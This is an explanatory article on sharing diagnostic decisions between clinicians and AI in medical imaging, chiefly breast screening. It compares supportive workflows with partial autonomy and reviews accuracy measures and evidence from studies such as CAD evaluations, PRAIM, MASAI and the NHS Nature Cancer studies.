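# Letting AI finalise some patient cases: partial autonomy compared with clinician-in-the-loop workflows

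## How can a clinician and an AI share a diagnosis?

In partial autonomy, artificial intelligence (AI) software issues the final result for some patients' cases and clinicians decide the rest. The software normally takes the cases that it scores as most clearly normal, and no clinician looks at them before the result goes out. In most clinical uses today, AI instead advises a clinician, who makes the final decision in every case.

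Those who think AI should only support clinicians see the clinician as a safeguard against the software's mistakes. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023), a statement from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, held that AI would only ever support radiologists, who keep the final decision on the report. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) doubts that this safeguard works as intended. It finds little evidence that clinicians perform better overall with AI advice, and argues that involving a human in every decision limits how much time AI can save. It proposes assigning each case to AI alone, a clinician alone, or both together.

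The argument is mostly about images such as X-rays, scans and tissue slides, because reading an image depends less on the rest of the patient's situation than work such as intensive care treatment does. Some of the largest studies come from breast screening, and a single mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) can show how the arrangements differ.

### One mammogram, five arrangements

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with no symptoms attends routine breast screening, and one of her images contains a faint shadow that could be an early cancer or ordinary tissue. Without AI, a European programme would normally use double reading, in which two readers assess her images separately, though in some services the second can see the first reader's conclusion. An arbitration panel settles disagreements, and in some places it also reviews every suspected cancer, as Kelly, Wilson and colleagues explain in *Diagnostic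 accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). The service then either recalls the woman for further tests or sends her a normal result and invites her to the next round, three years later in the UK.

In a sequential workflow, the radiologist first studies the images unaided and forms an opinion, for instance that a shadow is harmless. The software then displays its output, perhaps a ring around the shadow, and the radiologist looks again before making the final decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes this order in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that marks suspicious areas. In the FDA's description, the output appears immediately after a conventional reading, possibly within the same session. The FDA and many radiologists call such software a "second reader", which causes confusion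 because breast screening specialists also use the term for software whose result counts as a separate vote.

In a concurrent workflow, the ring is available as soon as the radiologist opens the images, but the radiologist still decides. This tends to be quicker. Gleeson and colleagues cite several studies in which radiologists looking for lung nodules on CT read faster, but performed slightly worse, when the marks were present from the start than when they were added afterwards. The same choice of timing exists outside imaging. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared physicians who consulted a diagnostic language model in series with those who worked alongside it throughout.

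Software that supports clinicians does not have to give a prediction for every case. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of more than 460,000 women in Germany, the software gave radiologists predictions only for exams it classified with high confidence as normal or suspicious.

A breast screening service can also let software replace one of its two human readers. One radiologist assesses the woman's images without seeing the AI result, and the software independently classes them as "recall" or "no recall". *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* compares two rules for when the AI reading can serve as the second opinion. The first accepts it whenever it matches the radiologist's. The second accepts it only when both favour no recall, so that a second person still reads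 suspicious cases. Under either rule, disagreements go to a second human reader.

Other services and researchers have divided the decision differently. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, describes a simpler workflow with no arbitration, in which a patient was recalled if either the radiologist or the software flagged the exam. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, included an arm that kept both radiologists and added the software as a third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI results, and any exam above a preset risk score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it.

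Software that only reorders the reading list does not contribute to the result. If the shadow scores high, the software moves the woman's images towards the front of the list, and a radiologist then reads them in the usual way. US regulations recognise a class of product for this purpose, and the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, specifies that such software "does not remove cases from a reading queue". Moving one patient forward makes others wait longer. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) therefore treats the list as two priority classes, AI-positive and AI-negative, and counts delays as well as time savings.

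Under partial autonomy, if the faint shadow scores below a preset threshold, the software finalises the case and the woman receives a normal result without a clinician reading her images. If it scores above, clinicians read the images, with or without AI advice. A Spanish team tried this on routine mammograms from 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. The software reported low-risk exams as normal, and radiologists double-read the others with AI support, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

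Sossavi and colleagues distinguish "gate-keeper" systems, which only issue normal results, from "decision-referral" systems, which also recall the highest-scoring women without a human reading. A woman whom the software wrongly recalls will see clinicians at her next appointment, but a woman whose cancer it misses may not see one until she has symptoms or the next screening round comes.

In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, but a radiologist still read every woman's images, so the trial did not use partial autonomy. The software scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the AI's marks on exams scored 8 or higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that the investigators still consider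 it necessary for at least one radiologist to read each exam.

| Arrangement | Who looks at the images | Who decides | When the AI output appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | A clinician, every case | The clinician | After the clinician's first opinion |
| Concurrent | A clinician, every case | The clinician | From the start of the assessment |
| Independent second reader | One clinician, every case; more clinicians if the AI and the first disagree | Clinician and AI where they agree; other clinicians where they do not | After the first reader's opinion, or only at arbitration |
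| Queue reordering | A clinician, every case | The clinician | Before reading, as a place in the queue |
| Partial autonomy | Clinicians, for the cases that the AI does not finalise | The AI for the selected cases; clinicians for the rest | Before any reading, to select cases; sometimes again as advice |

Each trial's results therefore apply to its own arrangement of radiologists and AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* makes this point about MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a third study, AI-STREAM. Good results with one radiologist per exam, as in MASAI, do not show what would happen with no radiologist.

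### What each arrangement assumes about the clinician

Sequential use assumes that the clinician's first opinion is independent and that the clinician will revise it selectively. A radiologist who knows the software will check the images next might look less carefully the first time. One who has already judged a finding harmless might defend that view when the software's ring appears, though giving way to every ring would be no better.

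In GEMINI, an evaluation of 10,889 women at a screening service in Aberdeen, reviewers had to be selective about which AI prompts they acted on (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). The researchers hid the AI opinion until routine double reading had finished, then released it for the 1,345 exams that the software would have recalled and the readers had not. Reviewers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers that routine reading had missed. Following every prompt would have meant recalling all 1,345. Reviewers most often dismissed a prompt because earlier mammograms showed no notable change. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration, so in those cases the review overturned a considered human decision. Changing a decision is probably easier in a separate review like this than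 when one radiologist must correct an opinion formed a minute earlier.

In concurrent use, the clinician doesn't form an independent opinion first. This approach relies on the clinician to weigh the AI's advice without anchoring on it, meaning without being swayed too far towards the first suggestion. The ring draws the eye to one place and perhaps away from another, and an unmarked image can seem reassuring. Experiments on the order of advice offer evidence on how well clinicians avoid anchoring.

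In both workflows the clinician has to be able to catch the software's errors. A familiar worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow machine advice even when it is wrong. Jia and colleagues also observe that AI and people tend to make different mistakes: image noise that a person would hardly notice can mislead the software, yet the software can also pick up signs of cancer that are practically invisible to the human eye. A human check is therefore useful but limited, because even a vigilant radiologist who sees nothing in the area the software has marked cannot easily tell a hidden cancer from a false alarm. Gleeson and colleagues warn that radiologists who train with AI may later struggle to challenge its incorrect predictions.

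When the AI acts as an independent second reader, the clinician does not have to weigh its advice during the first reading. If the radiologist and the software both miss an abnormality, no third opinion follows, so the arrangement depends on the two rarely missing the same abnormality. Arbiters also have more disagreements to resolve. When Kelly and colleagues simulated an AI second reader on 115,973 British mammograms, human readings before arbitration fell by 46.4%, while arbitration readings rose by 60.3%.

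Reordering the queue places the least demand on the clinician's judgement, but it depends on the radiologist giving postponed cases the same care as promoted ones, and on the rest of the hospital being able to use an earlier report. The second condition was not met in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial with 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. Prioritisation cut the median time to a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34, according to UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, an account from the London research centre that supported the trial. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

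A faster reading also does not help a patient whose cancer the radiologist then overlooks. In the trial, the software flagged the X-rays of 53 patients with lung cancer whose radiology reports identified no abnormality. They waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose flagged X-rays the radiologist also judged abnormal. Some of those 53 cancers may have been harder to see.

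Partial autonomy assumes that the selected cases need no clinician. A radiologist in a supportive workflow might miss the software's error, but under partial autonomy nobody has the chance to catch it, so the selection must be good enough to do without that check. One reason to accept this risk is to reduce radiologists' workload. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* points out that methods that merge a radiologist's reading with the model's prediction on every exam save the radiologist no work.

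It also assumes that clinicians work well on the cases that remain, but there is much less evidence for this. Many studies of such workflows are simulations, which take readings that radiologists made under ordinary conditions and calculate what would have happened if the software had removed some of them. de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations implicitly assume that a change in workload does not affect reader performance. Advocates hope that radiologists will perform better by spending the time they save on difficult cases. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) concludes that whether AI triage redirects attention in this way "remains undocumented". The remaining cases also include all those outside the software's scope. In GEMINI, the software excluded 1,260 mammograms, about one in ten of those it received, because they did not meet its conditions of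 use.

### Measuring accuracy when disease is rare

Comparing these arrangements takes a handful of measures, and one example can supply them all. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 80 of them have breast cancer. The prevalence, meaning the share of the people examined who have the disease, is 0.8%. A reader with a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 95% would produce these results:

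| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 70 | 496 | 566 |
| Reported as normal | 10 | 9,424 | 9,434 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags: 70 of 80. The other 10 cancers go unnoticed. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader clears, here 9,424 of 9,920, which leaves 496 false recalls. Both measures start from the truth about the patient. Predictive values start from the result, which is all that the patient has. The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who do have cancer, 70 of 566, or 12.4%. The negative predictive value is the share of women with a normal result who are free of cancer, 9,424 of 9,434, or 99.9%. The recall rate counts everyone whom the service calls back, with or without cancer, and comes to 5.7%. (In machine learning "recall" is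 another word for sensitivity; in screening it never is.)

These numbers are close to real ones. In the German data behind *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, the average unaided radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*. In the British data of Kelly and colleagues, the first human readers recalled 5.5% of women. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* found a prevalence of 0.64% to 0.71% in studies that counted only the cancers that screening detected, and 0.71% to 1.22% in studies that also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screen and the next scheduled one.

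The choice of which cancers to count affects sensitivity far more than prevalence. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months and recorded 2,001 cancers: 876 found at the initial screening, 336 interval cancers and 789 found at the next screen. The software's sensitivity was 54.1% measured against all of them and 91.3% measured against the 876 alone. Both figures are correct, but the larger count includes tumours that may have been invisible or absent at the initial screening. The smaller count omits every cancer that the original readers missed, so it cannot show whether the software would have done better than they did. A sensitivity figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the cancers it counts, and figures that count different sets of cancers are not comparable.

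Low prevalence distorts other measures more predictably. A program that labels every exam normal would be right for 9,920 of the 10,000 women, so its overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, would be 99.2%. The reader in the table finds 70 cancers but has an accuracy of only 94.9%, because the 496 false recalls count as errors and outnumber the cancers found. The program would also have perfect specificity, and only its sensitivity of zero would show that it misses every cancer.

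Negative predictive value is hardly more informative, because it looks excellent even when many cancers are missed. The empty program misses all 80 cancers and scores 99.2%, while the competent reader misses 10 and scores 99.9%. A poor reader with the same specificity who missed 40 would score 99.6%.

This matters for partial autonomy, where a developer might naturally report how often the finalised normal results are right. Suppose the software finalises 6,000 of the 10,000 exams, and these include 6 of the 80 cancers. Its negative predictive value on those exams is 99.9%, but 6,000 exams picked at random would include about 48 cancers and still give a value of 99.2%. A better measure is the share of all cancers that are in exams no clinician reads, which is 7.5% for the software and 60% for the random pick.

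Even that does not show how many cancers the arrangement loses. Clinicians reading all 10,000 exams would have found 70 cancers and missed 10. If the 6 cancers in the finalised exams are among those 10, the total found stays at 70. If clinicians would have caught all 6, the total drops to 64. The loss depends on how many of the same cancers the software and the clinicians both miss, and a study can measure this only by having people read the exams that the software would have closed.

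The calculation also assumes that clinicians perform on the remaining 4,000 exams as they did on the full set. Those exams contain 74 cancers, a prevalence of 1.85%, more than double the original. The FDA cautions in its advice on laboratory studies that adding diseased cases to a test set will probably change how readers perform, because the prevalence differs from that in practice. Partial autonomy similarly raises the prevalence among the exams that clinicians read, which could make them more alert or quicker to recall healthy women.

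## Does AI support make clinicians more accurate?

Clinicians often do better with AI advice in laboratory studies. Good evidence from everyday practice is more recent and comes mostly from breast screening. Software that is more accurate than a doctor in a test may still not improve that doctor's decisions, because the doctor has to notice the advice, judge it and act on it. The relevant comparison is therefore between clinicians with AI and clinicians without it.

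### The disappointment of computer-aided detection

Breast radiologists have used supportive software since the late 1990s. Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs marked areas of a mammogram that might be cancer, and the radiologist decided whether each mark deserved attention. The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, but in 2001 American radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, and CAD eventually cost more than $400 million a year.

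Early laboratory results looked promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer was found only after a negative screen. With CAD, they identified cancer in 42.1% of readings of those 31 cases, compared with 32.2% without it. They also recalled women without cancer more often, in 23.9% of readings compared with 16.9%. The program placed an average of 2.8 marks per case.

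The gain did not appear in ordinary American practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms radiologists read with CAD to 129,807 they read without it. Cancer registries showed which women developed cancer within a year. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Specificity hardly differed, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so unfamiliarity with it does not explain the result.

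Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. They may have come to assume that areas CAD left unmarked were normal. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had failed to mark it. They also urge caution about this subgroup, because the mammograms were not randomly assigned and most of these radiologists read only a small share of their cases without CAD.

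False marks were probably a large part of the problem. Even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues considered, it would reveal about one additional cancer per 1,000 women. Radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find that cancer.

At first, the evidence for the machine-learning systems that followed was not much better. A systematic review of 37 studies published between 2010 and May 2019 collected 107 results that had been tested for statistical significance. With software support, the measure used rose in 54 results, fell in 4 and showed no clear change in 49. Only six of the studies gave clinicians a typical mix of patients and the clinical information they would normally have, and 16 of the 20 results from those six showed no difference.

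Newer software produces far fewer false marks. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, counted 0.12 false marks per exam from a Google system, compared with 1.59 in an earlier British study of CAD. Radiologists can take marks seriously when they are rare. Researchers have also studied AI support outside the laboratory, in working screening programmes with hundreds of thousands of women.

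### What reader studies find

Outside breast screening, much of the evidence still comes from multi-reader studies, in which several clinicians read the same past cases with and without AI. Zhao, Packer and colleagues reviewed 34 such studies of chest X-rays, CT and MRI in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, and pooled the results of 23. Average sensitivity rose from 67% without AI to 79% with it, and specificity from 82% to 87%. Readers can raise sensitivity by calling more cases suspicious, but that lowers specificity, so a rise in both means they were telling cancer from other findings more reliably.

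The improvement can be much smaller. In one mammography study, AI support raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%, and reading time hardly changed. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) cite the study in *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging.

Less experienced readers usually gain the most from AI support. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a review, found the largest improvements among trainees, emergency physicians and other non-specialists. With AI, they missed fewer fractures but did not fully match the experts. Experts gained less in accuracy, but in some studies they read faster or picked up more subtle injuries.

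Three reader studies show how much the pattern can vary. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* tested residents and consultants in Singapore. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (Huo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five doctors on X-rays of young children. *Malignant cerebral edema after endovascular thrombectomy* asked neuroradiologists to predict dangerous brain swelling in stroke patients whose clot had been removed. The last two report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen patient with the condition as more suspicious than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

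| Task and measure | Readers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer on mammograms, sensitivity | Junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| | Senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% |
| | Consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% |
| Hip fractures in children, average AUC | One junior radiologist and two emergency physicians | 0.735 | 0.818 |
| | Two senior radiologists | 0.868 | 0.880 |
| Brain swelling after stroke treatment, AUC | Junior neuroradiologists | 0.647 | 0.678 |
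| | Senior neuroradiologists | 0.709 | 0.763 |

In the first two studies, the experts were more accurate to begin with, so the software had fewer errors to correct. The consultants' gain of 2 percentage points was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 6.4. The results therefore don't rule out that consultants benefit as much as junior residents, who gained 4.7 points.

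In the brain-swelling study, the senior readers gained more, but the numbers were small. With AI, they missed seven cases instead of eight and raised 10 false alarms instead of 14.

In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, a study of bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, AI also did not change the gap between junior and senior radiologists. Juniors spotted more lesions than seniors but classified them less accurately, and software that helps radiologists find lesions does little to help them classify what they find.

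The general pattern is often repeated but rests on limited data. Zhao and colleagues could compare readers by experience in only 13 studies, many of which had a single reader in one of the groups. For lung nodules on CT, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* found that sensitivity rose by 17.4 percentage points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. The senior figure came from only one study, and studies defined "junior" differently, so the review warns against concluding that juniors benefit more.

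### Why laboratory gains may not carry over

Researchers usually enrich a test set with far more diseased cases than a clinic would see, because otherwise each reader would have to review thousands of cases to encounter a few dozen cancers. On average, about half the cases in the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed had cancer. This higher share of cancers changes how far a reader can trust the software.

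Suppose a program flags 80% of cancers and 10% of healthy cases. In a test set of 500 cancers and 500 healthy cases, it raises 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 89% of its flags are right. Among 10,000 women screened, 80 of whom have cancer, it raises 64 correct flags and 992 false ones, so only 6% are right. A reader who follows every flag will do very well in the laboratory, but in a screening service would recall about a thousand healthy women. A radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of false flags may also dismiss the next correct one.

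Readers in laboratory studies also lack some of the information they would use at work, such as earlier mammograms, which can show that a shadow has been there for years. In the British study by Warren and colleagues, readers who settled disagreements between a radiologist and the AI said that earlier images changed their decision in 60% of the cases where they had them.

Radiologists may read images less accurately in reader studies, where no patient depends on the answer, than in real screening. Schiaffino and colleagues describe a review in which AI working alone clearly outperformed radiologists in reader studies, but only matched the decisions radiologists had originally made in real screening. If radiologists make more mistakes in reader studies, AI has more mistakes to correct there than in real screening.

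Many of the studies are also small. The 34 studies reviewed by Zhao and colleagues had a median of between five and six readers and about 160 cases, and there were concerns about bias in half of them. The children's hip study had 82 X-rays, 26 of which showed a fracture. AI support helped each of the less experienced doctors find only two to four more of those 26. All five doctors read the X-rays unaided first and with AI four weeks later. Because the order wasn't alternated, practice could account for part of the improvement.

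### PRAIM: more cancers found, but no random assignment

PRAIM, the German study in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, avoided most of these problems by observing radiologists' ordinary work. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 463,094 women. The screening programme uses double reading, with a consensus conference for suspicious exams.

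The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged the least suspicious exams as "normal" in the worklist before a radiologist opened them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious exams. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the software then showed an alert with the worrying area marked, and the radiologist could keep or change the decision.

With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women after statistical adjustment, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but chance could explain that difference.

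The result depends heavily on the adjustment, because radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI viewer. An exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used it. In more than half of these exams, only one reader did. Some radiologists read the exams tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI viewer lacked a zoom function they wanted for difficult cases, and sharing annotations at the conference was easier if everyone used the same program.

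The comparison group therefore had more suspicious exams, and presumably more cancers. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. The researchers replaced their original analysis with one that gave the most weight to exams that were about equally likely to fall into either group, based on their readers and the software's tag. They then tested this method with a placebo analysis, which should show no difference if the correction works. It showed a difference of 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could have missed a moderate bias.

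The safety net provides more direct evidence, because the software recorded when radiologists changed their minds. They saw an alert on 2,233 exams and reversed their decision on 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other reader might have caught some. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0.

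Finding more cancers does not always benefit women. More than half of PRAIM's adjusted gain in detection was ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Some cases would become invasive, but others would never cause harm, and women with those undergo treatment they did not need. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. The rates for invasive cancer were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, 142 of the 204 cancers found through the safety net were invasive.

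### MASAI: a randomised comparison

A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence of benefit, because it would mean that screening had caught dangerous tumours that previously surfaced later. The Swedish randomised trial MASAI counted interval cancers, which takes years of follow-up. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the analysis covered 105,915 women, of whom 53,043 had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard double reading.

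Doctors diagnosed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The trial met its goal of showing non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a preset margin of 20%. ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in cancer diagnoses in the years after screening, but the confidence interval extends from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces them.

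Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% in the control group to 80.5% with AI, while specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity could rise significantly without a significant fall in interval cancers because the investigators calculated it as the cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The published rates imply roughly 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with 262 and 93 in the control group. Radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards.

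Many of the other cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening round and counted as successes for ordinary screening too. Some might never have caused harm, but harmless early lesions are unlikely to explain most of the gain, because sensitivity improved for invasive cancer and not for in-situ cancer. Interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer large or more advanced tumours (38 compared with 48), though the investigators present this comparison as descriptive only.

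MASAI also reduced the number of radiologists reading each exam. The 44% cut in readings implies that two radiologists still read roughly one in eight exams in the AI group, while a single radiologist read each of the others.

For most women, the trial therefore compared one radiologist using AI with two radiologists working without it. This makes the result stronger evidence for AI support, because the software made up for the loss of a second reader and may have done more. It also means that MASAI did not measure how much AI would add with the same number of readers.

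The trial also cannot separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of its risk scores. Sossavi and colleagues note that women with the top 1% of scores were to be recalled unless the radiologist saw an obvious false positive. For those women, the software supplied a default decision as well as advice, which might account for some of the additional cancers detected.

A cleaner test would add AI marks without changing the number of readers. Sossavi and colleagues found two studies of this kind, both comparing periods before and after a service adopted the software. The pooled estimate was 31% more cancers found with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 10% fewer to 91% more. Across all 13 studies in their review, most of which were simulations, workflows with AI found almost exactly as many cancers as conventional reading.

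### The NHS studies: what arbitration does to a gain

Two studies of British screening, published in *Nature Cancer* in March 2026, tested Google's software as an independent second reader. In this arrangement the software supports clinicians only at arbitration, when they see its marks. Google employees co-wrote both papers.

Kelly and colleagues reported that the AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader detected 7.54. Each was assessed alone, so these figures do not show what the two achieve together. They also simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI. In services that arbitrate every recall, detection before arbitration rose from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women.

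Warren and colleagues then had people carry out the arbitration, using past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres who were followed up for at least three years. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, settled the 8,732 cases that needed a decision. After arbitration, nearly all of the advantage disappeared. A human reader plus AI had a sensitivity of 49.2%, compared with 48.0% for two humans, and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 96.5%. Detection rates of 7.8 and 7.6 per 1,000 were not significantly different. The sensitivities are low because the researchers, like Kelly and colleagues, also counted cancers diagnosed later.

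The loss was greatest among the cancers that AI might have helped to find early. Before arbitration, at least one member of the human-AI pair had flagged 32.4% of future interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two humans. After arbitration, these figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%. The arbiters overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, 80 of them for cancers that doctors later diagnosed between screens or at the next screening round.

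The researchers could check the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of them the software had not marked it correctly. In those cases, an arbiter who saw nothing wrong in the marked area was right about that area, even though the woman had cancer. In another 20 cases the software had marked the cancer but also other places, which may have made the correct mark less convincing. Only 24 cases had a correct mark and no others, so stubbornness does not seem to be the main explanation for the arbiters' decisions.

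The arbiters also knew that the software could not compare an exam with earlier ones, so they had a reason to dismiss a recall when the marked shadow had not changed. They correctly rejected 74% of the AI's recalls of women without cancer. More selective software, or marks with explanations, might let them keep more of the correct recalls without accepting the false ones.

These arbiters reviewed old cases, so no patient was waiting for their answer. The additional cancers in GEMINI, the Aberdeen evaluation, were found in an extra review after routine double reading, whereas the London study used AI to replace a reader.

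The software also flagged too many women when it was first moved into live screening. Kelly and colleagues ran it silently at two services in 2023, with a threshold based on images from 2016. At first it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had to adjust the threshold after about two weeks. If the software had been the second reader, arbiters would have had to review far more false recalls than planned during those weeks.

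### Where support has been shown to help

The case for AI support is strongest for mammography screening in European services that normally use double reading. In the randomised MASAI trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers without recalling more healthy women, and the larger PRAIM study supports this result. Neither study shows that AI support reduces deaths from breast cancer. In the London study, replacing the second reader with AI saved reading time and kept accuracy about the same, but did not detect cancers earlier. These results may still be reason enough for a service short of radiologists to use AI this way.

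Evidence for other kinds of breast imaging is weaker. Schiaffino and colleagues report that AI can shorten the reading of tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, by 23% to 29% without loss of accuracy, and can help classify lumps on ultrasound. They found no good studies of what happens once clinics adopt the software for either use. Commercial CAD for breast MRI has existed since the early 2000s but offers experienced radiologists little benefit. Writing before MASAI's final results, they recommended using all AI for breast imaging as an optional aid that radiologists may overrule.

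For lung nodules and other cancers on CT or MRI, the improvement has so far been shown mainly in laboratory studies. The same is true of fractures, although emergency doctors and trainees improve in enough of these studies that a real benefit is likely. A hospital still cannot tell from a set of X-rays enriched with fractures how many fewer fractures its night staff would miss.

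## Why does a clinician with AI often fall short of the better of the two?

A clinician who does better with AI than without it may still do worse than the AI alone. Most studies of AI support cannot detect this, because they compare clinicians with and without the AI but don't test the AI by itself. This matters for partial autonomy because, if a clinician's review makes the AI's answers worse in some kinds of case, leaving the clinician out of those cases could improve accuracy as well as save work.

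### What a team needs to beat both members

Complementarity means that a clinician and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. This requires the two to make different mistakes, and the clinician to be able to tell which is right when they disagree.

Suppose a clinician and a program each judge 100 X-rays as normal or abnormal, with these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
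| Clinician right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Clinician wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The clinician and the program disagree on 25 of the 100 X-rays. A clinician who settled every disagreement correctly would be right on 95 X-rays. One who always followed the program would be right on 85, the program's own score, and would get wrong the 10 cases that only the clinician had judged correctly. Following the program in a random half of the disagreements gives 82.5 on average, which is worse than the program by itself. To score above 85, the clinician has to settle more than 15 of the 25 disagreements correctly, and that requires some way of recognising the program's mistakes.

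The clinician can't correct the five X-rays that both they and the program misjudged, because the agreement gives them no reason to look again. If the clinician had also misjudged all 15 X-rays that the program got wrong, even choosing perfectly between the two opinions would get only 85 right.

### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, from medicine and other fields, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Comparison with the better of the two is a strict test, because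 the researchers knew which was better only after the experiment, and a hospital would have to know in advance.

Combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (an effect size of 0.46 over people alone), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (an effect size of −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

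One experiment used the same design and equally accurate AI for several tasks. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People were apparently less able to judge the AI's advice on the task they did worse at alone.

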